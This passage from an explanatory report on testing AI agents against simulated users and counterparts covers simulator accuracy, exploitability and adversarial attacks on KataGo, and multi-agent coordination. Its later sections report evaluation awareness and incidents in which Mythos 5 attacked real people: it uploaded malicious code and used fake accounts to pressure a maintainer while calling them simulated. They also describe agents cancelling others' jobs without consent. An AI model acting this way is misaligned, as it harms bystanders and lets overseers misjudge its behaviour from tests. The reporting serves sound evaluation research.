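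Naous and colleagues then tested GPT-4o as an assistant on 65 maths and programming tasks. Its average score was 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. They conclude that more realistic users expose weaknesses in the assistant, but without a score from real users, it is unclear which figure is closer to how the assistant would score with real people.

Some of the drop may come from faults in the simulated user. UserLM-8B communicated 76.7% of the information in the task, compared with 84.7% for GPT-4o. It also often added its own demands, such as telling the assistant not to use Python's built-in functions for finding the largest and smallest numbers. An assistant may fail because it wasn't given part of the task or because it followed an invented requirement, and such failures are unrelated to its ability to handle real users.

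The studies with human customers give further reason to doubt the lower figure. UserLM-8B scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, well below GPT-4o's 71.2. It sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. It also included 4.8 details, such as order numbers and email addresses, per message, compared with 2.6 for people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested three other models trained for role-play or human-like writing. Agents succeeded less often with all four models than with people, which the researchers attribute to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions. UserLM-8B had learned from short summaries of what people wanted from a chatbot, whereas τ-bench gave it a detailed account of a customer's order. It might do better after training on real customer-service conversations.

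### Predicting which conversations will fail

An agent could have the same success rate with people and with simulated customers but fail for different reasons. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) therefore looked at individual conversations as well as averages. They used 483 of the human conversations from the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time.

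The CUE method converts a recorded conversation into a list of numbers that represents how the user behaved. A small language model turns these numbers into written instructions about behaviour and style. CUE adds example messages from similar users to the instructions and gives both to a larger model, which plays the customer. CUE can imitate the user in a particular recording, or generate new numbers to create a user who is not in the data.

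The researchers compared CUE with the standard instructions from τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, and with two other methods. PPol searches for descriptions of users that make simulated conversations look more human, and RealUserSim writes profiles based on real conversations. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the agent's success rates with simulated customers and with people.

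| Customer's instructions | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21 | 9 | 21 |
| PPol | 45 | 22 | 34 |
| RealUserSim | 43 | 11 | 32 |
| CUE | 35 | 9 | 12 |

CUE was clearly more accurate than the standard instructions with one model, no better with another and worse with the third. With all three models, PPol scored highest on a measure of natural behaviour but predicted success least accurately. That measure favours PPol, because PPol's developers designed it using the same list of behaviours. Even so, the result is good evidence that making a simulated customer look more human can make the test less accurate.

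CUE was also only moderately good at predicting which conversations would succeed. Its best score was 0.62, where 1 means every conversation with a simulated customer had the same outcome as the matching human one. The same model scored 0.56 with the standard instructions. A simulator with the right overall success rate that assigned successes at random would score about 0.50. No simulator should be expected to reach 1, since two people with the same task can get different results. CUE also had an advantage it wouldn't have in a real forecast, because it had processed the completed human conversation before imitating that customer. Its training discourages it from retaining details of the task or the outcome, but can't guarantee that it retains none.

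Kantharuban and Mueller also compared how often the customer caused the failure. When Gemini played the customer, the share of failures caused by the customer differed from the share with human customers by 6 percentage points under CUE, 12 under the standard instructions, and more than 60 under PPol and RealUserSim. In the PPol and RealUserSim tests, the agent often failed because of something the simulated customer did, so fixing those failures might not help real customers.

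### Can the scores for simulators be trusted?

Scores are useful for choosing between simulators only if they fall when a simulator gets worse. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested this by planting ten kinds of fault in simulated users. They replayed the same sessions with and without each fault, and counted a scoring method as detecting the fault if any of its scores was reliably lower when the fault was present.

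*SimulatorArena* and SWE-Together, a test of coding agents, each detected six of the faults. VISTA, a toolkit for building simulated users, detected five, and the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none.

This is a poor result for the index, but the comparison was not entirely fair. The other methods produce several scores, any of which could detect a fault, and can score individual conversations, whereas the index gives a whole group one behavioural score. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also designed the index for customer service, but the sessions in this test involved building things such as web apps and games. The result shows that a developer shouldn't use the index to screen for faults in this kind of work. It is weaker evidence on whether the index can rank simulated airline customers.

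Some scores rose when the simulated users got worse. The researchers told one group of simulated users to approve work even when it was broken. Even VISTA's best score for evaluating simulated users was higher for this group than for a normal group in about 99% of comparisons. A developer who chose simulators by that score would therefore favor ones that approve broken work.

All four methods missed favouritism towards one agent, probably because a lenient user looks normal in any single conversation. Detecting the bias requires comparing how the same user treats different agents. This may be the most damaging of the ten faults for a company comparing its own agent with a competitor's.

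Simulators can treat agents unequally without being told to. In one session, a simulated user wanted a package for a new YouTube channel, including a logo and a banner. One agent delivered both as image files, while another delivered only text prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

The method that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues developed scores a simulator at three levels. The first is whether simulated users rank agents in the same order as real users do. The second is whether they behave like real users as a group, and the third is whether each one keeps the goals, requirements and personality of the person it represents. The researchers scored six simulators on 351 real sessions:

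| Simulated user | Ranking of agents | Group behaviour | Individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 with a user profile | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| *SimulatorArena* | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra with a user profile | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Luna with a user profile | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| *MIMESIS* | 27 | 82 | 61 |

No simulator came first at all three levels. τ²-bench and *MIMESIS* tied for second on group behaviour but were the worst at ranking agents, which is a simulator's main purpose. A developer who checked only group behaviour could therefore choose a simulator that ranks agents poorly.

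The new method detected favouritism easily when every conversation with the favoured agent had the fault, but it was barely better than guessing when only a tenth did. It also filters individual conversations poorly. With a threshold strict enough to reject 95% of the faulty ones, it kept only 10% of the normal ones. The agent rankings relied on the same language model to label both real and simulated users' reactions, so a mistake it made with both could make the two rankings look more similar than they are.

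Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend that developers compare agents on a broad set of tasks with simulated users, then repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with real people to see whether the agents rank the same way. Developers can also use the human results to correct the simulated scores.

### When changing the agent changes the user

Companies often compare two versions of a product with an A/B test, which assigns people at random to one version or the other. Random assignment makes the two groups similar, so a difference in the results must come from the product or from chance. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Illusion of Intervention* why a simulated A/B test can go wrong, even though it seems better because the developer can give both versions exactly the same customer.

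Suppose a developer compares two AI health coaches using a simulated user described only as a 30-year-old man. One coach asks technical questions about his training, while the other talks about exercise in general terms. The language model playing the user has to invent everything the description leaves out, based on clues in the conversation. With the technical coach it may play a serious athlete, because people who have such conversations usually are. With the other it may play someone who rarely exercises, so the two coaches would be tested on different people.

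Let x stand for the traits that the description leaves out, and let Y be the user's satisfaction. In a real trial, the average satisfaction with agent a is

Σₓ E[Y | a, x] × P(x | description)

In a simulated trial it is

Σₓ E[Y | a, x] × P(x | a, description)

The only difference is that the agent now affects how likely each kind of user is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of 30-year-old men are serious athletes. Athletes give either coach 6 out of 10, and everyone else gives either coach 8. In a real trial, both coaches would average 7.4. But if the simulated user is an athlete 80% of the time with the technical coach and 10% of the time with the general coach, the averages are 6.4 and 7.8. The developer would choose the general coach because of its 1.4-point lead, although neither coach is better.

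This bias differs between the two coaches, so comparing them doesn't cancel it out. Running more simulated conversations doesn't remove it either, because the model would still generate different kinds of users for each coach.

To test whether this happens in practice, Lin and colleagues had simulated users discuss a book or a film with an agent that spoke either well or badly of it. They then asked the simulated users about traits that the conversation couldn't have changed, such as race and citizenship. If both versions of the agent had met the same population, the answers should have had the same distribution, but for most of the models tested they didn't. They found similar differences in simulated opinion surveys when they put different leading statements before a question.

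Questions about race are a better test than questions about political views, because a conversation can't change a real person's race but a leading statement could shift the political views they report. In the book test, some models' answers about demographic traits hardly changed, while their answers to a question more closely related to the subject changed more. The measure of difference is also never exactly zero in a limited sample. The experiments are convincing evidence that the simulated population can change with the agent, but they don't show how often this would reverse the result of an A/B test.

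The obvious remedy is to describe the user in more detail, which Lin and colleagues did in rounds. In each round, they asked the simulated users in both conditions about a further trait, chose one of the answers at random, and added it to the description used in both. In the surveys, adding region, income, education and marital status at first made the problem worse for several models. Adding answers to questions about the survey's subject worked better. In the book and film tests, the method helped some models but did little for GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated effect of the agent usually settled after a few rounds, which suggests that more questions of the same kind would change it little. Checking whether the estimate is correct would still require results from real people.

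Tests such as τ-bench are less exposed to this problem because their instructions specify what the customer bought and wants. But the instructions often don't specify how patient the customer is or how experienced with computers. The test should count any impatience that a curt agent causes. However, if the model responds to the curtness by portraying the customer as someone who was always impatient, the test penalises the agent for a customer it would not have met. A developer can look for this by asking the simulated customers of both agents about something settled before the conversation began, such as how often they shop online.

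## What changes when the counterparts are other strategic agents?

A counterpart is strategic if it chooses its behaviour to suit its own goals, given what it expects the agent under test to do. Examples include opponents in a game and shopping agents that bargain for their customers. Developers can't just copy such behaviour, because the counterparts' policy h depends on the agent's policy π. A model that was faithful for one version of the agent may be wrong for the next. People also adapt to a deployed agent, but another company can train its software against a copy of the agent.

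### The best agent depends on who it meets

Suppose a shop is choosing between two selling agents, and its customers use AI agents to buy. An item costs the shop $60, has a list price of $100 and is worth $110 to every customer. Agent A never sells below $100. Agent B accepts any offer above $60. The buying agents start by offering $80. If the seller refuses, a persistent buyer pays $100 and an impatient one leaves. The table gives the shop's average profit per customer, using invented numbers.

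| Buying agents | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% persistent, 20% impatient | $32 | $20 |
| 30% persistent, 70% impatient | $12 | $20 |
| All know the seller's rule | $40 | $1 |

Agent A does better against the first population and agent B against the second, so a test can rank them only for a particular population. In the last row, the buyers have learned which rule they face. They pay agent A the full $100, which still leaves their customers $10 better off, and offer agent B $61. A model trained on the earlier conversations would keep offering $80.

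### When no model of the opponent is needed

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, whatever one player gains the other loses. Here a developer can obtain a guarantee that covers every possible opponent. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, set out the standard definitions. The value of the game, v, is the average score that an optimal player can secure whatever the opponent does. An agent's exploitability, ε, is how far its score falls below v when it faces the opponent best suited to beat it:

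ε = v − min over all h of J(π, h)

The minimum already covers every possible opponent, so for any h at all,

J(π, h) ≥ v − ε

For example, the value of rock-paper-scissors is 0 if a win scores 1 and a loss −1. Suppose an agent plays rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. Its worst opponent always plays paper, which wins 40% of games and loses 30%, so the agent averages −0.1. Its exploitability is therefore 0.1. It will average at least −0.1 against anyone, including an opponent that knows these percentages.

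The guarantee assumes that the agent's policy stays the same and that the opponent can't break the rules. It also requires exactly two players, since in a larger game the others could work together against the agent. It only gives a minimum. An optimal rock-paper-scissors player averages 0 even against a beginner who always plays rock, whereas a less cautious agent could win every game.

Match results can be a poor guide to exploitability, which is how much an agent would lose to the opponent best able to beat it. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent to play Leduc poker, a miniature version of the card game. It lost 0.72 points per game to a much stronger program, but its exploitability was about 2.4 points per game, slightly higher than that of a player choosing moves at random.

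### Searching for the worst opponent

To calculate exploitability exactly, a developer has to work through the whole game. Timbers and colleagues describe this as barely feasible for one form of two-player poker, with about 10¹⁴ decision points, and impossible for Go, with about 10¹⁷⁰. Researchers instead train an opponent to beat the agent and measure how well the opponent does. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent might exist. The guarantee requires an upper bound, so failing to find a way to beat the agent does not establish it.

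Such searches can miss much of the exploitability of even very simple players. In one poker test, Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent that found only 69% of the exploitability of a player that always calls. An older method did well against that player but found only 65% of the exploitability of a player that acts at random.

The best-known case involves KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary through repeated play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could also query KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's moves. With less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, the adversary learned to win 97% of games, even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

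The adversary beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Yet the adversary is not a strong player in general, since it loses to human amateurs. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without finding this weakness.

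KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to the program's training. The original adversary then lost almost every game, but after further training it won 47% of games against the new version. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested a later version of this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each. The table gives the results when the defended program searched 65,536 positions per move.

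| Defence | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training KataGo and an adversary in turn | 42% |
| A new Go program with a different type of neural network | 78% |

The first two defences probably helped. The original adversary had won 82% of 50 games against undefended KataGo, even when KataGo searched a million positions per move. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute. In the second defence, each new version of KataGo soon learned to beat the adversary it had trained against, but not the next one.

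An agent that only a heavily trained opponent can beat is better than one that anybody can beat. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one rare losing line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs before it can exploit the agent. Tseng and colleagues, for instance, trained an adversary with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended KataGo. The adversary won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096.

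These adversaries practised against a copy of the program, which a real opponent might not have. But a Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the attack just by studying the adversary's games, then won more than 90% of games against a KataGo program on a public server.

### Partners need shared conventions

A worst-case guarantee is of little use when the agent and its counterpart have to cooperate, because the worst possible partner does nothing or gets in the way. The selling example is partly cooperative, since both sides are worse off if there is no sale. Agent A is guaranteed never to make a loss, but an agent that never sells anything has the same guarantee.

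A good result in a cooperative task often depends on shared conventions. Two oncoming cars can pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. An agent that has only practised with copies of itself can learn either convention perfectly and then crash into someone who follows the other.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference between competing and cooperating with people using two small games. In the competitive game, the agent expects its opponent to play well and plans for a score of 3, but the human makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent expects its partner to help it score 8, but the human makes a mistake and they both get 1. This helps explain why agents trained against themselves can beat people at competitive games but may be poor teammates.

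### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They trained a model of human play on half the recordings and had an agent practise with it. They trained a second model on the other half for testing. They compared this agent with agents that had practised only with themselves or with other AI agents.

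The agent that had practised with a human model did much better than the others when partnered with the second human model. Then 60 people each played with one type of agent. The same agent did best in three kitchens and about as well as the best of the others in the remaining two. Tests with the human model had therefore identified the best type of agent but overstated its advantage.

Carroll and colleagues suspect that the advantage shrank because people adapt during a game, which their human model could not do. In one small kitchen, the agents trained without human data kept to one route for delivering soup, even when someone was in the way. People learned to move aside. A test partner that can't learn this will make an inflexible agent look worse than it would with people.

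Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, found that a varied set of artificial partners could work better than a model of people. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately, each with copies of itself, and save each one before training, halfway to its final score and at the end. The separate agents develop different conventions, and the saved versions differ in skill.
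2. Train a new agent to cooperate with all 96 saved versions, which no longer learn, so the new agent has to do the adapting.

Strouse and colleagues first tested the new agent with partners it had never met, then had 114 people play with it and with agents trained in other ways. It delivered the most soup in both tests, ahead of an agent trained with a model of human play. Removing the less skilled practice partners from training cut average deliveries from 10.6 to 4.7 with a model of human play, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner. It also reduced deliveries with people.

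The unfamiliar artificial partners therefore helped predict which agents would work best with people, at least in this game. The result is weaker evidence against modelling people, because the human models learned from only five recorded games per kitchen.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) later identified preferences that Fictitious Co-Play had left out. In one example, a person dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, but an agent trained with Fictitious Co-Play keeps adding onions, and the mixed soup is worthless. The agent's practice partners had all been trained to score points, so none had a personal taste that conflicted with the score. The paper proposes including practice partners with such preferences.

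*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced CoMeDi, a method that trains partners to have conventions that don't work well together. In one kitchen, the resulting agent was the only one tested that worked better with people than an expert human partner did, although the evidence was fairly weak (p = 0.045). *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) combines the two approaches by training a model on artificial partners and then adjusting it with a small amount of human data.

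### Testing with strangers

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) also tests agents with partners they have never met. It introduces Melting Pot, a set of more than 80 tests built on the premise that one agent's behaviour is part of another agent's environment. A researcher can therefore create a new test by putting different agents into an existing game, which takes much less work than designing a new one.

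The agents under test can practise in the game as much as their developers like, but never with the "background population" they will meet in the test. The test estimates the average of J(π, h) over counterparts h drawn from that population, g.

Leibo and colleagues give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. It may not know whether its cars will be rare or will soon make up most of the traffic. Melting Pot has a type of test for each case, and one more:

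- In visitor mode, the agents under test are a minority and have to fit in with the conventions of the others.
- In resident mode, they are the majority, and the question is whether they still cooperate well when a few strangers join them.
- In universalization mode, every player is a copy of the same agent.

The tests exposed weaknesses that did not show up in training scores. Agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward often coped worse with strangers than agents trained to maximise their own. Researchers can also measure how the background population fares, to detect an agent that succeeds by leaving others worse off.

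However, the background agents were also trained with reinforcement learning, so a good score does not guarantee success with people or another company's product. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) kept the rule that agents must not meet the background population before the test.

### Groups of language-model agents

The universalization test matters more now that developers deploy many copies of the same language model. Each copy may behave sensibly when tested alone, but the copies may all make the same choice when they would do better making different ones. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), AI agents and people received the same warning before choosing a road. In one mixed group, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44.

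*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows why testing agents one at a time can miss this. Each group of nine agents had to divide its requests between two resources, A and B. A group could finish all eight of its jobs only if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B. The researchers put a number in each agent's prompt. In 24 groups, all nine agents received the same number. In another 24, the researchers used the same numbers but gave each member a different one.

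| | Same number within a group | Different numbers within a group |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to A | 160 of 216 | 158 of 216 |
| Groups that finished all eight jobs | 0 of 24 | 9 of 24 |

The agents chose A almost equally often in both conditions, but those with the same number tended to make the same choice. In 17 of the 24 groups, all nine agents chose A. A simulated population can therefore match how often each choice occurs and still give the wrong result if it doesn't match how often agents make the same choice at the same time.

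Teams that share a goal can also behave differently from a single agent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but the researchers had made it impossible to do both. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents running on the same model.

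When a team of Claude Mythos Preview agents wrote the program, its sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than when one agent wrote it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about 1 point. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. Neither a single-agent test nor a team test on a different task would have predicted the Mythos Preview team's result on sepsis.

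Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent does its own part and none takes charge of the whole. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. The gap averaged 24 points across all five models and shrank to 4 when the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. This is good evidence but not proof, because the language model that labelled the behaviours had access to each program's results. The same behaviours explained the gap on the news task less well.

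Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and make one programmer responsible for meeting them. Every team member was a copy of the same model, so the developer already had exact copies of the counterparts. The single-agent test failed to predict the team's behaviour because it left those counterparts out.

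*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that work for different people and share something scarce. In one environment, researchers' agents share a budget for running AI models overnight. In another, programmers' agents compete to get their code into a release before a deadline. In a third, patients' agents seek urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. The study uses requests that a single agent could handle, and compares one coordinator acting for everyone with separate agents that can message each other.

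| Environment and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget: share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code release: share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

A coordinator has everyone's information in one place, so some of the difference is unavoidable when agents work separately. But agents also failed to act. When the number of users sharing the budget rose from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents missed some cases in which the facts about the patient's urgency had arrived over several calls. In 80% of those missed cases, at least one agent had ended up with all the facts.

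The models also differed in how often they interfered with other users. In the shared-budget environment, agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per session, while Opus 5 agents never did. A developer whose agent will share a budget with other companies' agents should test it with both kinds, because a test with Opus 5 alone would not expose it to this interference.

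In a fourth environment, where agents place a group order or book a trip, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as separate agents did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent often had not read it before ordering. In reruns of failed Opus 5 sessions, making agents read their messages first raised the success rate from 46% to 73%. Letting only one lead agent place the order barely helped, although a lead had greatly improved results with the shared budget. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's. These remedies require someone who can set rules for the whole group, and agents from different companies may have no such person.

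## What if the agent can tell that its counterparts are simulated?

A language model can sometimes work out that its customer is another program, or that its whole task is a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If the model behaves differently when it notices, its test score reflects behaviour that real people may rarely see.

Ordinarily, a counterpart model only has to be accurate where errors would change the agent's score. If the agent can recognize a simulation, the model must also avoid errors that reveal the test. For example, GPT-4o playing a τ-bench customer sends far fewer very short messages than people do. Many agents would handle a short "yes" and a polite full sentence equally well, so this error would not affect their scores. But an agent that took the polite sentences as a sign of a test might be more careful for the rest of the conversation. Even if the simulated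 customer were perfectly faithful, something else could reveal the test, such as an oddly named file.

### Two behaviours behind one score

Let π be the agent's behaviour when its counterparts seem real, and π′ its behaviour when they don't. Suppose the agent becomes suspicious in a share d of tests and a share f of real interactions. Suppose also that the simulation is otherwise accurate, so that each behaviour earns the same average score in a test as in real use. Then

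test score = (1 − d) × J(π) + d × J(π′)

real score = (1 − f) × J(π) + f × J(π′)

test score − real score = (d − f) × [J(π′) − J(π)]

The bias is zero if the agent is equally suspicious in both settings, or if suspicion doesn't change its score. This simple version ignores that some tasks may make the agent more suspicious than others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a refund agent lies about the cause of a delay in 10% of conversations when the customer seems real, and in 1% when it suspects a test. It suspects a test in 80% of test conversations and 5% of real ones. The measured rate of lying will be 2.8%, but the real rate is 9.55%. Now suppose the next version lies at the same two rates but suspects a test in 95% of test conversations. The measured rate falls to 1.45%, so the developer appears to have halved the problem, even though the agent treats real customers the same way as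 before.

The bias can also go the other way, because an agent that thinks other people are simulated may treat them worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, distinguish two cases. A test may overestimate how often a model misbehaves in real use if the model thinks its surroundings are simulated, and underestimate it if the model thinks someone is testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended.

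### How often models notice

Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 as part of their work on deployment simulation, which has a model write the next reply in recorded conversations. They used three measures:

- A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and classified it as real use or a test.
- A monitor checked whether the model's private reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test.
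- Another monitor looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the work.

| Source of conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use of ChatGPT | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (pursuing hidden goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
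| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the grader) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| AIME, a mathematics exam | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The classifier relied mainly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. When it misclassified real use as a test, the user was often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

Deployment simulation did well on all three measures, but it had the advantage that GPT-5.2 was continuing its own real conversations, so everything before the final reply was genuine. The result supports reusing real messages, but it doesn't show that a simulated user would be equally convincing. When a new model is tested before release, it also has to continue conversations that an older model helped to write, and it might notice that the earlier replies are not in its own style.

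Newer models can be far more suspicious in alignment tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If the model behaved differently every time it considered this, the score would come almost entirely from π′. A developer could look only at the remaining 4%, but those cases would be few and might be unusual.

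A model may also notice a test without mentioning it. In simulated security challenges run by Järviniemi and colleagues, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said 45% of the time that it was an alignment test. The question may have prompted some of these answers, so 45% is not a reliable estimate of how often the model had noticed during the task.

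### Does suspicion change behaviour?

Noticing a test is harmless if the model behaves as it would have otherwise. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this property evaluation invariance. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal state to look for cases in which awareness of a test influenced a choice. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic's report includes little about the size or direction of the effect. The effect could be a change of wording or a decision not to deceive someone.

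Comparisons between models are also hard to interpret when some models suspect a test more often than others. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models on 100 simulated security challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 5 in 1% and Opus 5.5 in none. The newer Claude models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

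Changing the evidence shown to a single model is a better experiment. In September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.

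Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in this transcript and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it hardly changed its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, and then it stopped. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often.

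Anthropic also built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time. The two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on the real internet than in this test. The AISI challenges raise the opposite worry, that they might behave worse. Developers therefore can't use these results to apply a single correction to every test score.

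### Making users and tools more believable

The simplest way to make a simulated user believable is to reuse a real user's words, as deployment simulation does, but this works for only one reply.

Williams and colleagues found that each aid they gave a model imitating tools, such as access to the original session, made its results more realistic, and that the gains added up. The original session also helps the model reproduce accidents such as a lost connection, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.

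They used agents to revise the instructions for the imitating model and the judge model over eight rounds, alternately making the imitation more convincing and the judge better at spotting it. By the end, the judge could only guess which session was real. A developer could tune simulated users in the same way. The measures of similarity to people described earlier are not enough for this purpose, since an agent might notice a difference that those measures don't capture.

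However, such a judge reads a finished session, but the agent under test can investigate its surroundings as it works and may find clues the judge never sees.

How believable a simulation is also depends on the agent being tested. In the AISI challenges, Opus 5 simulated the outside world. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and the other models did so in less than 10%. A developer should therefore check believability again for each new agent.

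More realism won't help with models that mistake real people for simulated ones. One model in Anthropic's incidents spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's report that a model showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal use. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated.

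### A test that reached real people

Real counterparts don't have to be made believable, but an agent can harm them. AISI learned this in July 2026 from a test that wasn't supposed to involve outsiders.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests in which agents had to find protected data on a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. Most of these runs used Mythos 5, which took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

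In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped every run within an hour. AISI investigated and found no resulting harm.

AISI concluded that the agent was trying to complete its task. In some runs, faulty instructions had led it to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the permitted scope, but it also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI had not specifically told it to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

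### What the simulated replay found

During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether this belief explained the attack:

1. They took the agent's summary of its progress from just before it submitted the malicious code, and replaced wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.
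3. They had Mythos 5 continue the task, with another model imitating the internet.
4. Separately, they asked Mythos 5 whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The instruction reduced attacks far more than the evidence about the maintainer did, but it should have prevented all of them.

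Mythos 5's belief that the maintainer was simulated looks more like an excuse for the attack than its cause. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for doubting it. The most common was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

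J(π′) and J(π) seem to have been close in this situation, so a more convincing simulated maintainer would probably not have changed the result. This conclusion is tentative because the replay was also a simulation, and a model's answers may not reflect what it believed while working. Mythos 5 wasn't the only model whose answers didn't match its actions. Six of the seven models tested often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people.

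### Consent and harm to bystanders

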